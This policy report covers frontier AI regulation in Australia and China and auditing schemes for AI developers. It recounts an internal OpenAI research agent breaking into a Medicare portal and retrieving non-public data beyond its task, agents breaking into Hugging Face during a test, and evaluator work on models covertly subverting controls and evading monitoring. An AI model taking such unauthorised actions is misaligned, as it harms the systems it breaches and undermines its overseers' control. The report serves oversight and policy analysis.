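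In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory Australian AI Standards, which the law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes as a reversal of the voluntary approach. A new Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) is responsible for designing them and putting them into law. Unlike ISO standards, these are rules that the government writes and Parliament has to pass. At first they mostly concerned subjects other than frontier safety. PM&C's *Office of AI* page mentions energy and water requirements for large data centres, and copyright. Frontier safety became much more prominent in September, when the government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website.

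### The Medicare portal incident

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. On 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

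| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |

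OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. Albanese called the direct implications minor, but he and his ministers were angry about the delay.

A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident. Counting from 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August, and the EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches on 17 August. OpenAI took at least 29 days. But it had already taken up to 54 days to find the breach, by reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A duty to report quickly doesn't help much unless the company also has to monitor its agents while they work.

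The government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. The warning then took about another week to reach the prime minister's office. So a reporting law also has to name an office that will read the report and knows whom to call.

### What the committee and the rapid review asked for

Parliament had set up a bipartisan committee on AI in August, and on 12 October its leaders sent Albanese early advice. They wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Developers would have to track incidents and report them by clear deadlines. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which summarises an ABC News report, adds that companies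 training frontier models in Australia would have to give the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, early access to those models.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised to the committee earlier that month. He said the company would support mandatory reporting, and that new monitoring let staff stop training if a model used the internet in a way it wasn't supposed to.

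Albanese's department (PM&C) meanwhile led a rapid review of the incident, together with the cybersecurity agencies, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, covered whether existing laws, penalties and information-sharing arrangements were adequate. They also linked the review to Australia's work on "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting", so the government was already looking abroad for at least one of its future rules.

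The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November but didn't publish the full report. Albanese suggested it was withheld for national security reasons. One recommendation is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. This is broader than most existing rules, because a model can misbehave without breaking into a computer system.

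Another recommendation is that the government consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if its model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that. Prosecutors could charge the developer without showing that anyone there intended the harm. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, similar to an older British one. A court would still have to decide which steps were reasonable, and a developer's lawyers would presumably point to whichever standards the company had followed. So far nobody has tested the existing law. According to Information Age, the Australian Federal Police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

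### Six duties and their likely origins

Ministers announced six duties on the same day, along with a regulator that could impose "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the duties but notes that there is no draft legislation, no start date and no definition of a frontier AI company. The government expects to announce more details by the end of 2026 and to take the standards to Parliament in 2027.

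| Proposed Australian duty | Nearest provision in the EU's code | Nearest provision in California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment | Security that stops attackers of a stated strength | A published account of how the developer secures unreleased weights |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Risk assessment, risk tiers and safeguards | Published thresholds and safeguards for catastrophic risks |
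| Allow independent evaluation | Outside testing before release, with exceptions | A report on what part outside evaluators played |
| Rapidly notify the government of incidents | Deadlines of two to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | A framework for the regulator, and a public summary only where necessary | A published framework |
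| Respond to updated standards and rules | Regular reassessment of the framework | A yearly review and a description of how the developer uses standards |

The duties on security, risk and incidents closely resemble European ones. The duty to publish a framework is closer to California's law, since the EU's code lets companies withhold most of their frameworks from the public.

Independent evaluation looks like a larger change. SB 53 doesn't require it, and under the EU's code a provider picks its own evaluators. Officials said that Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the assessments. It would do so routinely, whereas the EU's AI Office may conduct its own only in certain circumstances. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where qualified evaluators would come from. The question is reasonable because the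 institute has to compete with developers for staff, though the society's members would also benefit from the jobs.

The sixth duty is the least familiar. "Respond" could mean anything from reading a revised standard to obeying it, whereas SB 53 lets a company explain how it approaches new standards. If it means obeying, a committee in Geneva could change what Australian law requires. Australia's Legislation Act 2003 partly guards against this. Regulations can normally adopt an outside document only as it stood when the regulations took effect, unless Parliament has allowed otherwise. Parliament would therefore have to choose between fixing the rules to a version of a standard that will go out of date and letting outside bodies change the rules by revising the standard.

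Ministers credited the parliamentary committee, and Piper Alderman traces each of the six duties to a recommendation in the committee's letter. The firm's summaries of the government's plan and of the committee's final report name no foreign law as a source. The duties may resemble foreign rules without having been copied from them, because the EU's code and SB 53 themselves borrow from developers' frameworks, and Australian officials could have done the same. Knowing the source would still be useful, because an Australian court would have more reason to look at how the AI Office interprets a phrase if it knew Parliament had taken that phrase from the EU's code.

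The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, had been published by 24 November with 46 recommendations. It asks for alignment with international standards "where appropriate", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), and explains in more detail than the government how to check developers. Independent evaluators would work inside a company with "employee-like access" to its systems. Such access is fairly easy to arrange at a laboratory in Sydney, but the developers' main research offices and computers are overseas.

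### Checking a developer on another continent

The government's first source of influence is access to the Australian market, since the six duties would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in the country. A regulator could in principle bar a company that refused an evaluation. But Australia has about 28 million people, compared with about 450 million in the EU, so a developer would lose far less by leaving Australia than by leaving the EU, and Australian businesses would lose access to its model.

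Another weakness of market access is that it works best for products, because a regulator can withhold approval until it has seen the evidence. The agent that got into the Medicare portal wasn't on sale anywhere. To cover it, the law would have to impose duties on the whole company, including its research abroad. Even then, a developer with no Australian business could run an agent that broke into an Australian website, and the regulator would have no permission to withdraw.

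The committee's proposal on early access relies on a different incentive, the sites and electricity that companies want for data centres. The government wants these companies to train models in Australia, partly because it expects this to bring "access and influence". A company that accepted the offer would have some of its weights, logs and staff under the jurisdiction of Australian courts, but the proposal can't help with models trained abroad, for example in Texas.

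A regulator can also demand documents. It might require Birch, the less cautious of the two imaginary developers, to explain what its agents did on Australian networks in June, and fine Birch's Australian subsidiary if it doesn't answer. But Birch would choose which logs to send, and a regulator in Canberra could not easily tell what was missing, since even California got little from OpenAI when it used a subpoena.

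Because so much depends on what companies volunteer, the committee wants to extend "limited-use protections", which would prevent regulators from using a company's incident report to penalise it. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose a penalty based on what they found. The protections would make companies less afraid to report, but they would also make penalties rarer when the report is the only evidence available, as it often will be when the other evidence is overseas. They are probably worthwhile for near misses, which a regulator would otherwise never hear about, but harder to defend for a company that delayed its report for a month.

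Australia could also rely on tests by a friendly country. Britain's AI Security Institute has more experience with frontier models than almost any other public body. But a committee of British MPs found that it depends on developers' cooperation and has no statutory right of access to models, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. If Britain lost access, Australia would too. The institute also chooses its tests for British purposes. Services Australia couldn't have learned from a clean result on help with biological weapons whether an agent given an ordinary research task might break into its portal.

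Joint testing gives Australia some say in what gets tested. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science* describes exercises with the international network of safety institutes on how models behave in different languages and on the risks of agents, including data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks. Australia's institute also has agreements with frontier developers, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said in a speech that the institute was already testing the most powerful models. Joint exercises are mainly for improving methods. They can show that two institutes get different results from the same model and help explain why, but they don't establish whether a model meets Australia's rules.

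The committee suggested that developers training offshore could meet the Australian requirements through this network and related organisations. But for one institute's assessment to count in another country, both countries need a reason to trust it.

### How mutual recognition works for medicines

Drug regulators solved a similar problem with mutual recognition, in which each side accepts the results of the other's assessors. An agreement between the EU and Australia, in force since 1999, covers inspections of medicine factories. If a plant in Melbourne makes tablets for sale in Germany, inspectors from Australia's medicines regulator visit it, read the batch records, check that the air filters work and watch staff clean the machines. European authorities accept the resulting certificate and normally don't send their own inspectors, and the German importer doesn't have to test every batch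 again.

This took years of preparation. The two sides already had very similar rules for making medicines, and each examined how the other trained its inspectors and ran its inspections. They also agreed to warn each other about defective batches, and either can still inspect a factory itself if it has cause for concern. Each side relies on the other's inspectors to establish the facts but still decides for itself how much risk to its patients is acceptable, so Germany doesn't have to let a drug onto its market just because Australia has approved it.

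Hardly any of this exists for frontier AI. There is no finished standard for testing the models, so the institutes have no common rules to inspect against. Nobody has formally examined whether one country's evaluators are competent enough for another to rely on them. Australia hasn't passed the law that would specify what evaluators should check, and Britain's evaluators, unlike drug inspectors, can't demand access.

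An AI model's safeguards or tools may also change within a month, unlike the ingredients of a tablet from an approved production line, so an institute's findings would have to specify the model version, its settings and an expiry date. Governments would also have to agree on secrecy rules, because the most useful reports on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks are those they are least willing to send abroad.

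Private audits raise a similar problem. Birch will need an auditor in Illinois from 2028, and might offer Australia that auditor's report. But the auditor will mainly check whether Birch followed its own framework, so even an honest and competent report wouldn't show that Birch had met its Australian duties. Recognising a foreign assessor saves work only if both jurisdictions need roughly the same things checked.

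### China's adaptations of frontier safety policies

China also imports standards, but it has its own frontier developers and a state system for turning foreign texts into national standards. It has adopted ISO 31000 as GB/T 24353 and ISO/IEC 42001 as GB/T 45081. GB marks a national standard, and T means it is recommended rather than mandatory.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) proposes a place in Chinese law for the safety policies of Western developers. China handles emergencies such as floods and epidemics in four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. Chinese authorities were extending this system to AI, but the first two phases still lacked concrete procedures. Zhang and colleagues argue that frontier safety policies could supply them, with tests before release and safeguards planned in advance.

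Treating a frontier safety policy as an emergency plan suits China well, because officials there already work with graded warnings and prepared responses. But the two systems differ in who decides when to issue a warning. The state weather service issues typhoon warnings, and shipping companies have no say in whether a storm meets the threshold. Under a frontier safety policy, the developer usually runs the tests and interprets the results itself. To make the policy work like an emergency plan, China would have to give a public body the ability and authority to do the testing.

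The most detailed Chinese adaptation is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also builds models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It keeps ISO 31000's sequence of steps and adds thresholds like those of Western developers. Each risk has a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" that a developer must not cross. A model below both lines is in the green zone and can go into routine use. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer must suspend its development or deployment.

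The two organisations also changed how a developer gets from a test result to a level of risk. Analysts consider where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. Western frameworks often consider only the abilities. The Chinese method also takes account of changed circumstances, but analysts have to judge how much these add to the danger without figures from the framework.

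The laboratory and its partners then applied the method to a range of models from 2025. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and for most, the team could not rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the results now matter less than their publication under a fixed scheme. The same laboratory helped to write the lines, ran the tests and develops models itself. No outside body was responsible for checking its conclusions or could require other developers to use the framework.

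### What Chinese regulators check

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, known as TC260, published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second version a year later. Both cover many risks, including cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and the second puts more emphasis on loss of control. Like the general risk-management standards, they list what organisations should consider but don't specify when a developer has to stop.

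TC260 has been much more exact about content. Under its 2024 security requirements for generative AI services, a provider has to test its model on at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. Unacceptable content ranges from discrimination and privacy violations to material that undermines the state. The committee later turned these requirements into a recommended national standard.

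The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, backs the committee's requirements. It requires public AI services that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register, and providers use the committee's requirements to prepare. China therefore has numerical criteria, an assessment and a consequence for failing, which is more than most countries have for any aspect of AI. But the pass marks suit chatbot moderation. A model could meet a 95% refusal rate and still be unsafe because it helped with one in 20 requests for a pathogen. Much of the assessment also protects the government's control over political speech, which Australia would not want to import.

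Chinese developers also matter to Australia because many of them publish their models' weights. Australian companies can download these models even if the developer has no office or customers in the country. The developer may not count as operating in Australia, in which case the Australian regulator would have nobody to fine. However, the AI Safety Institute could run the model on its own computers without asking permission, so it could check the finished model more thoroughly than a closed American one. It still couldn't see how the developer trained the model or what went wrong during training.

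### How much to copy

A country in Australia's position has strong reasons to copy. If Australia requires the same risk assessment as the EU's code, Alder, the more cautious developer, can submit the report it has already written for the EU. A different assessment would mean more work for a market a sixteenth the size of the EU's, and Alder might release its models in Australia later or not at all. Copying also gives a small regulator guidance and test methods that it could not afford to develop.

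Importing standards leaves Australia dependent on decisions made abroad. It has one national vote in ISO and none on the EU's code, whose legal status European legislators changed in 2026 without having to consult Australia. It also depends on other countries for the models. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the parliamentary committee says that American export controls briefly cut Australians off from the most advanced models in June. The academy was asking for $200 million a year for computing, so it had a reason to emphasise the episode, but the committee's report also records evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions can affect access, even when they come from close allies.

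China avoids some of this dependence by rewriting the standards it borrows. It can do this because its developers have to deal with its regulators whatever the rules are. Australia can't rewrite standards as freely, but it doesn't have to copy everything. It can borrow test methods, report formats and security controls, which are much easier to share than to duplicate, and foreign revisions to them would seldom do Australians much harm.

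SB 53 defines an incident so narrowly that it might not have covered the Medicare breach. If Australia copied this definition to spare companies trouble, its law could leave out the incident that prompted it. Parliament would do better to write its own definitions of a serious risk and a reportable incident, and to require companies to report directly to an Australian office instead of through Brussels or Sacramento.

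## Auditing borrowed from finance as a way to verify adherence

A regulator that can't inspect a foreign AI laboratory has to rely on somebody who can. Investors have the same problem with companies' accounts. A Canadian pension fund that owns shares in a Korean shipbuilder can't count the steel in the yard, so it relies on the opinion of an accounting firm that has counted some of it. Accountants have spent more than a century working out when to trust such an opinion, and in 2026 American politicians and AI companies began to borrow from them.

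### What an audit opinion rests on

An audit involves a company that makes a claim, people who rely on the claim, and a competent auditor who is independent of the company. For example, a shipbuilder's managers claim that their accounts give a fair picture of its finances. The auditor checks this claim against agreed criteria, in this case accounting standards, which specify such things as when a company may count a half-built ship as revenue.

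The auditor then needs sufficient evidence, and where it starts looking depends on what it is checking. To check that recorded sales took place, it starts from the ledger and looks for contracts and payments. To check that the company has recorded all its debts, it starts from bank letters and suppliers' invoices, because an unrecorded debt does not appear in the ledger.

Nobody checks every invoice. Auditors decide how much to test with a simple model:

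audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance of a serious error before any controls, control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% chance of approving accounts that contain a serious error. If it puts inherent risk at 50% and control risk at 40%, its tests may miss at most a quarter of the serious errors that get past the controls. In practice, auditors mostly use ratings such as "high" and "low" instead of percentages, but weaker controls still mean more testing.

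A full audit gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. The auditor writes that, in its opinion, the accounts are fair. A cheaper review gives limited assurance. The reviewer mostly questions managers and compares figures, then reports that nothing came to its attention to suggest the accounts are wrong. Neither conclusion means the company is a good investment.

### The White House accord

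On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers of controls and audits, which The National Law Review calls familiar from other corporate compliance systems. This arrangement closely resembles what American listed companies have had to do since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in response to accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

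| Layer of the accord | Equivalent in a listed company | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment | Controls over financial reporting | How good a control has to be |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Internal audit | Whether the team is independent of research managers |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | A registered accounting firm | Who qualifies, which methods to use, and whether to publish the report |
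| An independent committee of the board | The audit committee | What the committee must do about a serious finding |

The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no agency to supervise it. Its wording also gives the auditor no outside criteria. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the third layer, under which the auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides what they are intended to do. If Birch, the less cautious of the two imaginary developers, intended its filter to catch half of all requests for help with pathogens, an auditor could truthfully confirm that the filter works as intended.

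The timetable is also a problem, because an auditor could start work a month before the company has finished the standards to be audited against. Officials and companies met on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Still, the original accord had no dates.

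### The planned Standards Authority

Someone has to write the missing criteria and decide who may audit. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would share models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, and most board members would be independent experts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had argued for a federal agency that could block unsafe models.

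OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that they had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. No launch was publicly known by early December.

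Without government involvement, the plan leaves out much of what makes FINRA work. FINRA can fine and expel brokers, and a broker generally can't deal with the public without being a member. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves most of its rules. A developer that left the Standards Authority could keep selling models, and nobody has said what powers the authority would have over developers that stay. The authority could still be useful, because certifying auditors would define who qualifies as one under the accord's third layer, but the companies would have a large say in who may examine them.

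### Four assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to adapt audit opinions to frontier AI. It comes from AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, and defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a reader can place in an auditor's conclusion.

| Level | Time and access | Main evidence | Rough cost |
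|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | The auditor's own tests and the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to models' internals, plus logs, safety cases and staff | Direct evidence, including repeats of the company's tests | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, data and relevant messages | Continuous monitoring and records of all computing power | Several million dollars a year |
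| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; everything, including hardware and surprise visits | Tamper-evident records and several separate audit teams | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. It can find a model that readily explains how to make a controlled substance, or an obvious gap between two documents, but not whether staff follow the documents. A sample conclusion is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, which is close to the accountant's wording, "nothing came to our attention". Brundage and colleagues accept that people in some other fields wouldn't call this an audit.

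At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on what it has seen for itself. It can find careless work and selective reporting of favourable results, but it assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it and that the areas it sampled are typical. Financial auditors can't so easily assume they aren't being deceived, because their standards require them to consider the risk of fraud in every audit.

An AAL-3 auditor may examine any system or decision, and must be paid by someone other than the company it audits. An audit at this level should catch most concealment. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think it may be necessary for verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

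They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of 2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if companies and governments invested heavily, but they were unsure about both. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, but even if AAL-2 cost five times as much as they estimate, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would take in that amount in a little over two hours, so cost is unlikely to hold leading developers back.

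The scheme is useful because readers otherwise can't tell a three-week test from a year's investigation. Many of its authors work for organisations that carry out or might sell such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and so have an interest in more auditing. The levels measure only how thoroughly an auditor looked, so a company could pass even an AAL-4 audit, which gives great confidence in its findings, by meeting weak criteria.

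### One claim at four levels

Suppose Birch tells its customers, "We test every model for dangerous biological capability before release and apply the promised safeguards." An auditor would break this statement into smaller claims, as auditors do with a set of accounts.

To check "every model", the auditor should start from a source that Birch's safety team doesn't control, such as the billing system's list of models that customers pay for, and look for a test report for each. To confirm that the tests took place, it should trace the reports back to the raw answers. To check "before release", it should compare the date of each final report with the date of the model's first customer request. To check the safeguards, it should read Birch's promises and then try to break the filters from an ordinary customer account, because Birch might treat a known auditor account differently.

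| Level | Records | Model access | Interviews | Repeat tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Reports on one model, a summary of safeguards, signed statements | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off | Key staff who test and approve models | The auditor's own private biology questions |
| AAL-2 | Release checklists, decision records, samples of logs, the full safety case | Some access to internals, with all safeguards removable | Safety, security, policy and product staff | A sample of Birch's tests, and a check that customers get the tested version |
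| AAL-3 | All detailed logs, training data, relevant messages and computing records | Full access to every model | Anyone relevant | Automatic tests that flag changes |
| AAL-4 | Records that nobody can alter unnoticed | Full access, with proof from the hardware of what ran on it | Anyone, at short notice | Tests by several separate teams, and attacks on the monitoring itself |

The samples at AAL-2 can miss a good deal. Suppose Birch released 60 models and updates last year and skipped the biology test for three of them. If the auditor picks six at random, the chance that it misses all three is

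(54 × 53 × 52) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.72

The auditor would have to pick 38 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Looking for a report takes little work and repeating a test takes a lot, so a sensible auditor would look for all 60 reports and repeat only a few of the tests.

Sampling models from a list can't reveal a model that is missing from it. To look for missing models, an auditor at AAL-3 can compare the capacity of Birch's chips with the work that Birch says they did. Suppose Birch has 10,000 chips and can't account for 5% of their time over 30 days, or 15,000 chip-days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the missing time is enough for about 5 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Birch could not have trained a new frontier model in that time, but it could easily have given an existing model extra training in virology.

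An AAL-4 auditor would probably find that too, although it could still miss a completely new way of evading its checks. But the largest omission is in Birch's own sentence, where Birch promises a test "before release" and so doesn't have to test a model that only its staff and agents use. The auditor could confirm the whole sentence with very high confidence while an untested model worked inside Birch's network with its filters off. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, not while running in a product on sale.

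Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, not only its best-known model. They warn that an audit can correctly find that one product behaves well but miss a riskier internal tool, perhaps one with wider permissions. At AAL-1, an auditor is unlikely to learn that the tool exists.

### How far test results generalise

A model's score on a biology test is harder to interpret than a supplier's invoice for steel. Brundage and colleagues distinguish between whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure (construct validity) and whether it resembles real use (ecological validity). Questions about failed experiments test knowledge, but the danger is that a novice succeeds in a laboratory with a model's help, which also takes practical skill. And a model that does poorly in an exam might still give useful guidance to someone who sends it photographs of their equipment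 every day for a month.

Testers who spend a week on a model may also miss an ability that a determined group would find in three months. A developer may have trained the model on the test questions, deliberately or not, which makes its safety results look better than they should. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep auditors' questions or train on them, and suggest that auditors hide distinctive markers among the questions to detect later whether a model learned from them.

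An audit opinion on last year's accounts stays true because it covers a finished period, but a test result for an AI model applies only to the version tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, and to expire when any of them changes. That requires agreement on which changes matter. Accountants have rules of thumb for how large an error must be to count as serious, often around 5% of profit before tax, but there is no agreed equivalent for changes in a model's abilities.

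The amount of material to review also limits audits. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and spent six days on site in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers deserve credit for disclosing this, but some of their evidence came from systems that nobody had audited.

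Detection risk is very hard to estimate for frontier models. Accountants have some idea of how often a stock count misses an error, but nobody knows what share of a model's dangerous abilities a month of testing misses. An auditor who reported a 5% risk of being wrong about a model would have no basis for that figure.

### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

Many technology companies already pay accounting firms for SOC 2 examinations, which compare a service company's controls with criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company may add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the reliability of its processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

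In a Type 2 examination of Birch, the accountants might check whether the company promptly closed the accounts of a sample of 25 former staff. They would then give an opinion with reasonable assurance, which would help show that former staff can't log in and copy the weights but would provide almost no evidence about whether Birch's model can help make a pathogen.

The AICPA has therefore joined with AIUC, a company that sells insurance for AI agents and runs a standard for them called AIUC-1. Their offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, which adds quarterly technical tests of agents, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Quarterly tests suit AI better than yearly ones. If they had covered OpenAI's research systems, the chance of a test falling within the 69 days before OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in would have been about 76%, compared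 with 19% for a one-day annual audit. But a test of an agent on sale to customers would have missed the problem.

The main advocates of these services have a financial interest in rules that require more reports. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which provides AI assurance and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the AICPA represents the accountants who carry out SOC 2 work. Desai's criticism of the accord is still sound, because two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Evaluators also should not judge controls they helped design.

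AIUC has a better reason than most to be strict, because an insurer that certifies a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage. Brundage and colleagues, who include two people from AIUC, suggest for this reason that insurers could pay auditors. The incentive works well for ordinary losses, such as an agent issuing refunds by mistake. It is weaker for a catastrophe, because an insurer can't lose more than it owns, and an attack that kills thousands of people could cause losses many times that amount.

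### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the agreements partly as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House accord.

| Organisation | Task | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
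| METR | Look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and assess its monitoring | Free to choose what to investigate in the first task; the scope of the second was still under discussion |
| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training and help correct unwanted behaviour | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will also publish findings |

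Depending on the task, OpenAI offers the evaluators much more access than a customer gets, including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Apollo will use such evidence to assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting controls, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. These claims are much easier to audit than a promise of "robust safeguards" because they are specific enough to be proven false.

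OpenAI also keeps a good deal of control. Apollo may examine only agreed models, periods and questions, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable.

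Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's summary of the unusually detailed rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo may explain how the omission affects the conclusion. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a test, Apollo can't publish this unless it confirms it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. Financial auditors have a stronger version of this right. When a client withholds important evidence, they must qualify their opinion or decline to give one, which tends to alarm banks and investors.

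The terms have improved since the summer. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review. Both had escorts and worked on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the redacted material on their own.

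But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the partners credible, but thinks they fall well short of that pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, is harsher and objects to the company's control over what evaluators see. It also notes that METR's work will be narrower than METR proposed in October. METR had wanted roughly the access that an employee studying the same questions would have, including to code and infrastructure. The critics are right that the agreements fall short of the pledge. Still, Apollo's access looks closer in depth to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, though its scope is far narrower than the whole-company view that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

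Goodfire's role is the hardest to call an audit, because Goodfire will help OpenAI fix the models it studies. That help may well do more for safety than a report would, but accountants learned after Enron to keep auditing separate from other work for the same client. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and $27 million from other services. OpenAI would do better to count Goodfire as a contractor and leave its work out of reports to the White House on independent assessments.

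### Staff who talk to evaluators

Interviews can reveal what records leave out, such as a test that everybody knows is useless, but they depend on staff feeling safe to answer. According to a report by the news agency RBC-Ukraine on OpenAI's pilot, several researchers had earlier lost their jobs for passing confidential information to METR's evaluators.

A company has a fair argument for discipline here. An evaluator that works for several developers could reveal one developer's training methods to another, even by accident, and a company that can't control what information gets out will let fewer outsiders in. The counterargument is that employees who see colleagues dismissed will answer the next evaluator's questions as briefly as possible, and the evaluator can't tell whether they are being cautious or have nothing to report.

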